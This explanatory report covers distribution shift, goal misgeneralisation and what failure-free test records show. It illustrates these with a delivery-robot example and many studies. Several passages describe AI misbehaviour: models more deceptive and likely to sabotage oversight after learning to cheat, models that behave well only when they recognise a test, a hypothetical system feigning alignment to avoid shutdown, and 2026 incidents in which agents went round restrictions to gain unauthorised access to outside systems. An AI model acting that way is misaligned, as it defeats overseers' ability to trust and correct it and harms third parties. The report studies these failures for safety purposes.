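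It is less clear how much this matters for ordinary training, because the experiments mostly use brief training on machine-written data that repeat one kind of bad behaviour. Developers usually train on a wide mixture for much longer. When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on human-written data, the effects were weaker and the model was sometimes incoherent. They also found that models that had learned to cheat on real programming tasks showed no broad misalignment on the main test, but were more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

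Some evidence also comes from realistic training. Dubiński and colleagues cite work at Anthropic in which emergent misalignment appeared in the company's production reinforcement-learning setup, and inoculation prompting substantially reduced it. They argue that harmful examples would usually make up only a small part of an ordinary training dataset. Their own experiments with mixed data suggest that a model trained on such a dataset could pass standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembled the harmful examples.

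## Distribution shift: its kinds and its effects

The delivery robot's record comes from one building over one period. If the manager later moves deliveries to night-time, or the tenants redecorate, the robot works in conditions that differ from those in its record. How much harm this does depends on what has changed.

Let x be what the robot observes and y the right answer, such as "stop" or "drive on". P is the distribution that produced the record, and Q is the one that produces the situations the robot meets in use. P(x) is how often each observation occurs, and P(y | x) is how likely each answer is to be right for a given observation. Multiplying the two gives the joint distribution, P(x, y).

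### Six kinds of shift

In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs changes but the right answer for each input stays the same, so Q(x) ≠ P(x) while Q(y | x) = P(y | x). For example, more trips take place at night, but the right action for a given dark image of a trolley does not change.

In *label shift*, the frequency of each answer changes (Q(y) ≠ P(y)), but the distribution of inputs for each answer stays the same (Q(x | y) = P(x | y)). Suppose the robot judges from an image whether anyone is at a desk to take the parcel. More desks are empty in August than in May, but an empty desk looks the same in both months.

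In *concept shift*, the right answer to the same input changes: Q(y | x) ≠ P(y | x). For example, a green light above a lift used to mean the lift was free, but after a refit it means engineers are working inside.

In the fourth kind, some situations fall outside the record's *support*, the set of situations that P can produce, so Q(x) > 0 for some x with P(x) = 0. If nobody ever brought a glass vase into the old building, a vase in the new one is outside the support. A record without vases can't show whether they were impossible there or just rare.

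The last two kinds are defined by their cause. In *drift*, Q changes over time, for example because carpets fade or tenants move in and out. In *feedback shift*, Q depends on the robot's own policy. People who learn that the robot always gives way may start stepping in front of it, so it meets more people at close range than it did on the recorded trips. Either cause can produce any of the four changes above.

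A robot's mistakes can also cause feedback shift. Suppose it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error at each step in familiar situations, but a single error takes it somewhere so unfamiliar that it acts wrongly for the rest of the trip. A trip of 600 steps would then contain about 18 wrong steps on average, compared with 0.06 if each error affected only one step.

### Which shifts are visible without right answers

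New observations are easy to get because the robot's camera supplies them, but right answers are usually harder to get, since someone has to provide them or wait for the outcome. Engineers can detect covariate shift by comparing new images with old ones. They can detect situations outside the support in the same way, if the comparison covers the features that are new.

Under label shift, engineers can calculate the new share of occupied desks from the robot's reports, without checking any desks. Suppose tests on the record show that the robot reports "occupied" for 90% of occupied desks and 20% of empty ones. If a fraction q of all desks is occupied, it will report "occupied" at a rate of 0.2 + 0.7q. With 80% of desks occupied, that is 76%. If the rate falls to 48% in August, q must have fallen to 40%. Zachary Lipton and colleagues published a general version of this method in 2018. The method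 gives the wrong result if the desks look different, for example because tenants have started leaving coats on their chairs.

Concept shift can occur without any visible change in the inputs. If the lights above the lifts are green as often as before, comparing images will not reveal that green now means something else. Drift and feedback are as easy to detect as the changes they produce. Methods for noticing unfamiliar situations during use come later in the report.

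### Reweighting the record

When the inputs shift within the support, engineers can often correct for it by giving some recorded trips more weight. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 recorded trips took place at night, and the robot failed on 1% of day trips and 15% of night trips. Its average error was

0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 15% = 1.14%.

The manager then raises the share of night trips from 1% to 20%. If nothing else changes, the average error becomes

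0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 15% = 3.8%.

We can estimate the new average from the old trips by giving each trip an *importance weight* of Q(x)/P(x), the new frequency of such trips divided by the old. A night trip gets 0.20/0.01 = 20, and a day trip gets 0.80/0.99, or about 0.81. The weighted average of the recorded losses is then 3.8%. In 2000, Hidetoshi Shimodaira analysed the use of such weights in fitting a model. In training, the weights multiply each trip's loss, so if a policy has to trade day performance against night performance, they shift the balance towards night. The weights make little difference to a network that already fits every recorded trip perfectly, because a loss of zero stays zero whatever its weight.

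Weighting also makes the record less informative. A standard measure of what remains is the *effective sample size*, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is

10,000² / (100 × 20² + 9,900 × 0.81²) ≈ 2,150.

By this measure, the 10,000 trips are equivalent to about 2,150 trips from the new mix. That figure is too high for estimating the failure rate, because most of the uncertainty comes from the night trips, and there are only 100 of them. The standard error of the 3.8% estimate is about 0.7 percentage points, roughly what 700 fresh trips from the new mix would give.

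If the record holds no night trips, weighting fails because the formula for the night weight divides by zero and there are no trips to apply it to. Changing the weights of the day trips only produces another estimate of the day error. The night error could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the overall error could be between 0.8% and 20.8%.

When the inputs are camera images rather than a simple split into day and night, engineers have to estimate the weights. They can train a classifier to distinguish old images from new ones and convert its probabilities into ratios. This still assumes that the right answer for a given image hasn't changed. If the cleaners start leaving cables on the floor at night and the camera doesn't detect them, engineers would be applying a weight of 20 to an outdated failure rate.

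### A bound on error after a shift

In *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (2010), Shai Ben-David and colleagues gave a more general guarantee for yes-or-no decisions. For any policy h in a class H,

error_Q(h) ≤ error_P(h) + D(P, Q) + λ.

The first term on the right is the policy's error under the old distribution. The second, D, is a *divergence*, a measure of how much the two distributions differ. It is the largest difference, over all pairs of policies in H, between how often the two policies disagree under P and how often they disagree under Q. The third, λ, is the lowest sum of errors under P and Q that any single policy in H can achieve.

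To prove the bound, let h* be the policy that achieves λ. Under Q, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree, so its error is at most the error of h* plus their rate of disagreement. Moving from Q to P changes that rate by at most D. Under P, the two can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement is at most the sum of their errors. Adding these up gives the bound.

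Engineers can estimate the first term from a held-out test and the second from unlabelled images of both buildings. They can't check λ from the record, because it depends on the right answers under Q. Suppose the robot has to decide whether to enter a lift, and the light above it is green in 30% of images both before and after the refit. The robot's measured error is 1%, and D is 0 because the images look the same. But the refit reverses the right answer when the light is green, so any policy is wrong on every green light either before the refit or after it, and λ is at least 0.3. The robot's true error after the refit will be about 30%, but without new right answers the engineers would estimate it at 1%.

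The bound inspired methods that make D small by training a network to represent old and new inputs similarly, but this can make λ larger. Suppose half the corridors in each of two buildings have red carpet, and these corridors lead to the lifts in the first building and to the stairwell in the second. A representation that keeps only carpet colour makes the buildings look identical, but a rule learned from it in the first building gives wrong directions in the second. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) explains that matching inputs often aligns features of this kind, such as an image's background, instead of the features that cause the right answer. In its tests with misleading correlations and little data from the new domain, some of these methods did worse than ordinary training.

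### Accuracy on the line

The bound allows for very large losses after a shift, so researchers have measured how systems perform in practice. WILDS, a benchmark from 2020, includes 10 real-world datasets, among them satellite images and microscope images of tissue. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) reports that, on WILDS, even methods that excelled on synthetic tasks had substantial performance gaps under natural shifts.

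Methods designed for new distributions didn't clearly outperform ordinary training, which minimises the average loss. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a common test for these methods with seven datasets and nine baseline algorithms. Ordinary training, when carefully implemented, matched the state of the art on every dataset. The comparison also depends on how researchers choose between trained models, since they can't base the choice on test results from the new distribution. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without a rule for this choice is incomplete.

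In 2021, John Miller and colleagues reported a pattern they called *accuracy on the line*. Across many models, higher accuracy on the original distribution went with higher accuracy after a shift, and the models often lay close to a line on a graph. This suggested that the best way to prepare for a shift was to build a better model for the original data, and that harmful shortcuts were rare in practice.

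Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They argue that many of these benchmarks contain no shift that would make a shortcut harmful. Such a benchmark is *misspecified* for measuring robustness to shortcuts, because a model can rely on shortcuts and still score well.

Suppose recognising lift doors takes the robot to the lift 90% of the time in every building, while following the red carpet works 95% of the time in the original building. If the carpet works 93% of the time in the test building, the carpet policy does better in both buildings, and accuracy is on the line. The test exposes the shortcut only if the carpet's success rate falls below 90%. The same idea underlies a condition in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* that the misleading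 correlation must reverse or weaken enough after the shift. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues show that accuracy on the line disappears when a shift reveals a model's reliance on such correlations.

The researchers checked leading datasets and found that most still showed accuracy on the line. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article on the work, gives an example similar to the surgeons' ink marks around skin lesions. In a set of chest X-rays, many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. The researchers recommend choosing benchmarks without accuracy on the line and not averaging results across datasets, since an average can hide a method's failure on one of them.

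The pattern can also hide failures within a single dataset. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard test sets for groups of related examples that didn't follow the pattern. They found groups, some containing over half of the shifted test set, in which models with higher accuracy on the original data did worse. Because their method looks for such groups, the result doesn't show how often a deployed system would encounter them.

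The criticism is that accuracy on the line can't show that a policy is free of shortcuts, which someone needs to know when a single failure could be a catastrophe. The pattern can still hold. If a new building resembles the old one in the ways that matter, the policy with the better test score will probably still be better there.

### Shifts within and beyond the support

Researchers rarely know how far a test case lies from a language model's training data, because developers keep that data secret. Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, avoided this problem by training small transformers from scratch using a set of programs that they could list completely. The set contains about 7 million programs, each a formula in one variable x with up to six operations, such as addition or sine. The model receives 1,000 pairs of inputs and outputs and must write a program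 that reproduces them all.

Voigt and colleagues measured the distance between programs in two ways, by how their outputs behave and by how their code is built. They then distinguished *density generalisation*, the ability to cope with a change in how often different programs occur when the support stays the same, from *support generalisation*, the ability to cope with programs from a region that training left out.

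The density generalisation experiment used three training sets of a million programs each. One covered program structures evenly, one covered behaviours evenly, and a "diverse" one varied both. The table gives the percentage of new programs that each model got right on the first attempt.

| Training set | Diverse test | Behaviour test | Structure test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 15.5 | 13.2 | 18.4 |
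| Behaviour | 9.9 | 30.5 | 10.6 |
| Diverse | 19.3 | 18.9 | 19.5 |

Switching from the behaviour training set to the diverse one raised success on the diverse test from about 10% to 19%. The diverse model was the only one that did about equally well on all three tests, but the behaviour model did better on the test that matched its training set, reaching 30.5%. If engineers know exactly which situations a system will meet, training for those situations can work better than training on diverse data.

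To test support generalisation, Voigt and colleagues trained models on programs from the central 80% of each space and tested them on the outer 20%. For behaviour, success was 13.1% both inside and outside the training region, but for structure it fell from 18.8% inside to 13.0% outside, a relative drop of about 30%. All the programs use the same few symbols, so the drop came from unfamiliar arrangements of familiar parts. The gap persisted in larger models.

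These networks had only two to eight layers and wrote their answers without intermediate reasoning. The results therefore separate the two kinds of shift clearly but provide little evidence of how large the effects would be in a modern language model.

### Unfamiliar programming languages

Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, tested large models on programming languages invented as puzzles or jokes. Brainfuck programs are written using eight single-character commands that move along a row of memory cells and change their values. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. GitHub, the main public site for sharing code, had about 685,000 projects labelled Python, 2,028 labelled Brainfuck and 125 labelled Whitespace.

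The best models solved all 80 problems in Python or JavaScript. The highest score in the puzzle languages was 11.2%, by GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98, where the program is laid out on a two-dimensional grid. The models had the language's documentation in their prompt, and in the condition that produced this score they could also revise their code up to five times after seeing its output. In these languages, no model solved any problem outside the easiest quarter. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised scores by only 0.8 percentage points on average.

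Lack of training data can't fully explain this, because the inventors also made these languages awkward to use. The number of public projects also predicts the scores poorly. Befunge-98 had only 86 projects, fewer than Whitespace, yet no model solved any Whitespace problem.

Later results were considerably different. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave the problems, in four of the five languages, to agents that could edit files, run code any number of times and submit up to three answers per problem. The table compares the agents' average scores with the scores their developers reported on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairs to public Python projects.

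| Agent | SWE-bench Verified (%) | Four puzzle languages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.6 | 86.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.2 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 (highest effort) | 78.2 | 99.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8 | 11.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.3 | 24.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73.0 | 32.5 |

GPT-5.4 had solved no Whitespace problems in the first study but now solved all of them. The model was the same, so its earlier score measured what it could do without these tools, not a fixed limit on its ability. The agents' scores on familiar work also predicted their scores in the puzzle languages poorly. Kimi K2.5 was within three points of the leader on SWE-bench Verified but came last in the puzzle languages.

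In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate code in the unfamiliar language instead of writing it directly, a technique called *metaprogramming*. On one problem, Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck directly, but the program failed. It then wrote a Python generator, which produced 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck that passed every test. When Sharma and colleagues forbade metaprogramming, GPT-5.4's score in Brainfuck fell from 79 problems out of 80 to 29, and Opus 4.6's fell from 64 to 27.

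Describing the technique to weaker agents barely helped. Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without the description, but 64 when it also received a library of general-purpose Python helpers. Haiku 4.5 solved only 7 even with the library. Knowing that a new problem can be converted into a familiar one is therefore much less useful than being able to convert it.

Sharma and colleagues can't inspect the models' training data, so they don't claim that the languages are outside the training distribution. The experiment is better evidence of how agents perform with little experience than with none.

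### Whether scale makes new cases familiar

Some researchers expect very large and varied training sets to solve most of this problem, because few situations will then be truly new. Good evidence supports part of this claim. Voigt and colleagues' diverse model was stable across all three tests, and the programs that models solved after a shift were on average closer to a training example than those they failed on. They suggest that internet-scale data puts almost any benchmark problem close to something in the training set. The coding agents' skill in a familiar language also let them solve problems in an unfamiliar one, which is another reason for optimism.

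Voigt and colleagues also see limits to scale. In their experiments, each equal gain in success required multiplying the computing power by a constant factor, so with scale alone, each gain took more additional computing power than the last. In the Stanford HAI article, Salaudeen disputes the assumption that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in deployment. A larger dataset can contain the same misleading correlation many more times.

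An experiment in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) shows why the kind of variety matters. It used handwritten digits whose colour hinted at the label. In two groups the colour usually agreed with the label, and in a third it usually disagreed. Standard methods did well on the first two groups and badly on the third. Adding another group in which colour agreed with the label left the worst result far below the typical one, while adding a group in which it disagreed brought the two much closer. Likewise, a million more trips through buildings where red carpets lead to lifts would help the delivery robot less than a modest number through buildings where they lead to stairwells.

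Concept shift is harder to overcome with scale, because past data can't show what a green light will mean after next month's refit. A more capable model might still cope if someone puts up a notice beside the lift, because the new meaning is then part of what it observes. The first EsoLang-Bench results are a reason not to rely on this, since the models were given the rules of each language and still failed on nearly every problem. The later agents could run their code and correct it as often as they needed, but a robot outside a lift may not be able to test its reading of the notice safely.

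## Goal misgeneralisation: competent behaviour towards the wrong end

Suppose engineers move two delivery robots to a new building, where each fails on half its trips. One gets stuck against unfamiliar furniture. The other avoids every obstacle but follows the red carpet, which in this building leads to the stairwell. The second robot fails no more often than the first, but it can do far more harm because it can still navigate well.

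Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, define it using two other terms. A system is *capable* of a task if brief tuning is enough to make it do the task well, compared with learning the task from scratch. Its behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if it already does well at that goal without any tuning. Goal misgeneralisation occurs in a new setting when:

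1. the system has the capabilities that the intended goal requires there;
2. its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal;
3. its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

Shah and colleagues describe their definition of capability as provisional, since it is hard to say exactly what a neural network is capable of.

### Three failures that look alike

In one example, an agent has to visit coloured spheres in a correct order that changes each episode. It gains reward for each correct sphere and loses reward for each wrong one. In training, an expert bot often visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it.

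When the agent's view was turned upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent, which is a loss of competence. When a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order replaced the expert, the agent followed the bot skilfully past every obstacle and did far worse than a random policy. It kept following even though it could observe its reward falling. This is goal misgeneralisation, because the reward was correct throughout and the agent could still find its way around.

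A badly specified reward can also produce skilful but unwanted behaviour. If the engineers reward the delivery robot whenever its tray becomes lighter, it may learn to tip parcels onto the floor. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes this failure from goal misgeneralisation by the system's score on its training reward, which is high when the system exploits a flawed reward and low when its goal has misgeneralised. Correcting the reward would stop the robot tipping out parcels, but it would not help the agent that followed the wrong bot.

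### The displaced coin

The best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a platform game in which the only reward is for collecting a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided obstacles and reached the end of the level, but generally ignored the coin.

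An agent that ignores the coin will still often run into it, so a raw success rate can mislead. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment in which the trained agent got the coin in 59.1% of 50,000 test levels. A simple policy that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.5%. The small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. Shah and colleagues found that making the coin invisible hardly changed their agent's reward. In Langosco and colleagues' runs, however, the agent missed the coin less often than a policy blind to it would have, so the coin may have had some influence.

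The definition also requires that the agent could have learned to collect displaced coins quickly. Armstrong and colleagues' second agent provides some evidence for this. Their company's proprietary algorithm produced two candidate goals from unlabelled images of the new levels, and a human could pick the right one by comparing two pictures. The agent then trained on the chosen goal for another 100,000 time steps, compared with 200 million in the original training, and got the coin in 71.7% of levels.

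More levels of the same kind would not have prevented the failure. With enough training levels and time, Cobbe and colleagues' agents learned to play all CoinRun levels almost perfectly, but every level had its coin at the far right. Training on such levels teaches an agent to run and jump, but not whether the goal is to get the coin or to go right. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. In Shah and colleagues' version, spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to learn to find them anywhere.

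If informative levels are much rarer than 2%, training on the average reward may not teach a policy to handle them. If the coin is displaced in one level in 1,000, ignoring it there lowers the average reward by at most 0.1%. Training can instead minimise the largest expected *regret*, the gap between a policy's reward and the best possible reward in the same environment. For a policy that ignores the displaced coin, the regret in that level is the entire reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves, within its formal model, that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it approximately minimises the largest expected regret. In its grid-world tests, existing regret-based methods were more robust than standard training, though they did not always find the policy the theory requires. These methods also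 need a level generator that can produce the informative levels.

Engineers may not know which levels those are. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange a woman's meetings with friends, which always took place in restaurants. The goals "book a restaurant" and "arrange what she prefers" required the same action for every past meeting, but different actions when she wanted video calls. Nobody could list all the conditions that never varied in training, such as the absence of a pandemic.

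The two goals need not agree perfectly in training either. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent earned reward for collecting apples and lost it when monsters caught it. Shields destroyed monsters but earned no reward. Agents trained on 25-step episodes mostly saw levels full of monsters, where shields were useful. In 200-step episodes, they often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so they collected fewer apples. This was a feedback shift, because the agents themselves had removed the monsters. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had encountered levels without monsters and did not make this mistake.

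### Two language-model examples

Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt containing ten worked dialogues. In each, the model had to ask the user for the values of exactly two unknown variables to evaluate an expression. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns. But when the user asked for 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before giving the answer, 8, even though the prompt included an instruction to answer once all the values were known. Its behaviour was consistent with the goal of asking at least one question before answering, which fitted all ten examples.

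Shah and colleagues' other example is less clearly goal misgeneralisation. InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Its training may have contained few harmful questions, so that the goal "give an informative answer" fitted the record as well as the intended goal did. But OpenAI had told the people who rated answers during training to put helpfulness before harmlessness. If they preferred answers like this one, the model did what the reward favoured, which would not be goal misgeneralisation. Shah and colleagues do not settle which explanation is correct.

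### Whether "goal" is only a description

One could object that Gopher's question about the number 6 may merely copy the format of its examples, and that calling this a goal adds nothing. Likewise, the CoinRun agent may be just a network that outputs "right" for most images.

Shah and colleagues accept part of this objection. Their definition draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, in which an observer explains a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had goals. The definition does not require the system to represent a goal internally or to have desires. The behavioural reply is that such an explanation can still be tested, because it can predict what the system will do in situations not used to form it.

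Langosco and colleagues made one such test precise. For any path through a grid, they compared how probable the path would be if the system were heading for some goal with how probable it would be if the system were following a fixed rule from observations to moves. Paths that reliably led to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while the probability was only 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route. The researchers constructed these paths themselves and acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

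There is stronger evidence from trained agents. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. Most of the agents then trained on a second object. Brown and Young tested every agent in mazes containing two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and gave each object a score s for each agent. The model's probability that an agent chooses A over B is

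1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B))),

so an agent should choose an object that scores one point higher about 73% of the time. They fitted the scores on three-quarters of the pairs. In the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often 89.7% of the time. Nothing in training had required the agents' choices to be consistent in this way.

Goals from the first stage of training also persisted through the second. If the objects in the two stages shared a feature, such as both being crosses, agents came to value that feature more, and the new object's other feature less, than they otherwise would have. Retraining an agent on the right goal may therefore not fully remove the old one.

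It is harder to predict which feature an agent will follow before observing the agent's behaviour. Shape generally mattered more than colour in Brown and Young's mazes. But in a maze test by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to reach a yellow line followed colour 89% of the time when choosing between a yellow gem and a red line.

The objection still has some force because several goals can fit the same behaviour. For example, the CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall rather than to the right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable, and the agent passed through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there. Yet the *critic*, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so it had generalised differently from the part that chooses actions. An observer who infers a goal from past episodes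 has the same problem as the learner, since a finite record fits many goals.

### Reinforcement learning as a choice between policies

Training with a correct reward can make a system worse at tasks it already knows how to do. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a language model in which they could observe this.

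The researchers made two versions of each of 375 multiple-choice science questions, identical except for a first line that read "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". They then wrote answers for two invented characters, who each begin by giving their name. Alice answers correctly on set A and refuses on set B, while Bob does the reverse. After fine-tuning on equal numbers of answers from both characters, Gemma 3 1B, a small model, answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the rest, with an accuracy of 0.40 on both sets.

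Reinforcement learning on set A alone then rewarded the model for each correct answer, but not for using either name. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on set A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, close to the original model's 0.65, but its accuracy on set B fell to 0. Training on set B instead had the opposite effect. The questions were the same in both sets, so the model had not lost the ability to answer them. Training had changed which policy it used, similar to the change proposed in the persona explanation of emergent misalignment.

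Barzdukas and colleagues analyse a simplified version of this process. Suppose a model chooses policy i with probability w_i, and that policy earns an average reward r_i on the training tasks. The policies themselves stay fixed, and training adjusts only a number η_i for each, with w_i proportional to e^(η_i). Gradient ascent on the average reward R = Σ w_i r_i then changes each number at the rate

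w_i (r_i − R).

If Alice earns 0.6 on set A, Bob earns 0 and their weights are equal, then R is 0.3. Alice's number rises at a rate of 0.15 and Bob's falls at the same rate. The formula does not include behaviour on set B. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the weight of every policy with less than the highest training reward approaches zero. They also prove that if two policies tie for the highest reward, the ratio of the larger weight to the smaller grows, so a policy that starts with twice the weight of the other ends up with more than twice.

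This second result may partly explain another of their experiments, which shows how a model might still fail under distribution shift even if developers keep retraining it on the latest tasks from real use. The researchers marked questions with a year from 2024 to 2027 and taught a model three policies, which answered questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones. The policies supplied 80%, 15% and 5% of the training answers respectively. After reinforcement learning on 2025 questions, the model used the 2025 policy 81% of the time and still did poorly on 2026 questions. The 2026 policy would have earned the same reward on the 2025 questions, but it had started with less weight. Training on 2026 questions then raised the 2026 policy's share to 96%. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout because none of the three policies answered them.

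The effect appeared in more than one model and with more than one kind of marker. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after reinforcement learning on one of the two sets.

| Version | Set used in training | Other set |
|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | 40 → 63 | 40 → 0 |
| Larger model (Gemma 3 27B) | 46 → 92 | 44 → 0 |
| Wrong letters instead of refusals | 40 → 65 | 40 → 15 |
| Two different question collections, no markers | 17 → 34 | 37 → 0 |
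| Policies that reason in English or Chinese, no names | 38 → 87 | 55 → 11 |

The researchers put all of these policies into the models themselves, and mostly used small models, short multiple-choice questions and obvious markers. They found it difficult to remove several of these simplifications at once. The experiments show that reinforcement learning can select a policy that fails elsewhere if the model already contains one, but not how often ordinary training produces such policies.

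### Testing and deployment as two distributions

A line of text distinguished the two sets of questions, but any feature that differs between testing and real use could have the same effect. Suppose an engineer walks behind the delivery robot on all 1,000 test trips. A policy that slows down near stairwells only when someone is following would have a perfect safety record. Another thousand trips with the engineer would not expose the flaw, because the test distribution would still include no trips without one.

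Barzdukas and colleagues point to extensive evidence of *evaluation awareness*, the ability of leading language models to distinguish artificial tests from real use. They also cite reports of models reasoning about how a grader is likely to score them. A model that can tell tests from real use won't necessarily act on the difference, but a good test score can't rule out that it behaves well only in tests.

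A policy that is careful only in tests can arise without any intention to deceive. It earns the same training reward as a policy that is careful everywhere, so which one the system learns depends on the learner's inductive bias. Shah and colleagues also describe a more worrying possibility, a system that pursues another goal but behaves well in training because it knows that people would otherwise shut it down. The two kinds of system would look the same in every test they recognised as a test.

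Developers can make tests harder to recognise, for instance by removing dates from prompts, and can monitor systems during use. Shah and colleagues also suggest examining a model's internal computation, because a score based only on outputs cannot distinguish between policies that produce the same outputs. They warn that using this examination as a training signal might produce a model that can deceive it too.

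### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents acted on real systems while being evaluated. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covers an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

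These cases could be goal misgeneralisation, or the agents could have been following a tendency that training had rewarded. OpenAI's account better supports the second explanation. The report describes *reward hacking* (getting a high score by unintended means) as a common problem in training and evaluations, and persistence as valuable but liable to amplify misalignment. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI attributed the attack mainly to an internal model "trained to be highly persistent and diligent in its work". The software developer Simon Willison (2026) suspects that the key to explaining the events is that they began in a training run, and notes that OpenAI mentioned a reward signal.

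The most useful evidence for applying Langosco and colleagues' distinction would be the training episodes in which agents reached a restriction, with the reward they received for stopping and for going round it. If agents had often earned reward by going round restrictions, the reward was at fault, as it may have been with InstructGPT, and developers would need to correct it. If training had rewarded persistence only within the rules, and the agents then persisted beyond them, their goal misgeneralised. Both could be true, because a reward for shortcuts inside a closed test does not by itself determine what an agent will do to a real company's computers. If agents had rarely met such restrictions in training, developers would need to add episodes in which the right action is to stop.

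## What a record without failures shows

Suppose the engineers test the delivery robot's finished policy on 10,000 new trips, and nobody falls down the stairs. If every trip has the same probability p of causing a fall, independently of the others, the chance of this clean record is (1 − p)^10,000. If p is 1 in 1,000, the chance is about 1 in 22,000, so the test almost rules out that value. If p is 1 in 100,000, as it is for the earlier policy B, the chance is about 90%, so a clean record is hardly any evidence against that value.

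### The rule of three

By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest value that remains is the 95% upper limit, which solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the limit is

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the *rule of three*, the earlier bound for clean records applied to a class with only one policy. At 95% confidence, the only term left is ln 20 ≈ 3.0. The trips have to be new because training selects the policy from a much larger class.

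After 10,000 trips without a fall, the chance that the robot causes a fall on any given trip could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, ten million trips in use would lead to about 3,000 falls. This figure is an upper limit rather than a forecast, because the same record also fits a robot that never causes a fall.

Dividing 3 by the target for p gives the number of clean trips needed to show that p is below it. A target of one in a million takes three million clean trips, and one in a billion takes three billion. With 100 robots making 25 trips a day each, the first test would last about three years and the second about 3,300. A single fall during the test raises the numerator from 3.0 to 4.7, so the second test would need 4.7 billion trips.

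### What breaks the calculation

A record without failures is weaker evidence when the trips are not independent, as with any held-out test. One robot making 25 trips a day would need 400 days to make 10,000 trips. Suppose the robot can cause a fall only when someone has propped the stairwell door open, and the door stays open or shut all day. The 10,000 trips then provide only 400 samples of the door's position. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/400, or 0.75%, on the share of days with a fall.

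A small shift can raise the limit several times over. Suppose that in a new building one trip in 1,000 passes an open stairwell, which no test trip did. The test provides no evidence about those trips, so the robot could cause a fall on all of them. The limit on its overall rate therefore rises from 3 to 13 in 10,000.

The rule also applies only to a fixed policy, and software updates can change the policy. If engineers update the robot after every 1,000 trips, 10,000 clean trips support a limit of 3 in 10,000 for the average of the ten versions, but a weaker limit of 3 in 1,000 for the latest. Restarting the count after each failure can also mislead if the engineers report only the final run. A robot with p = 1 in 3,000 has a 3.6% chance of completing 10,000 clean trips. If its engineers respond to each fall with an ineffective fix and restart the count, they have about a 30% chance of getting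 a clean run within ten attempts.

Finally, the maker of a system often chooses the test. Ten thousand trips along corridors without stairs support a limit only for such corridors, whether the engineers avoided stairs on purpose or didn't think of them. If the maker chose harder trips than average, the limit would be cautious, but outsiders can confirm that only if they know how the maker chose the trips.

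### How many miles a car needs

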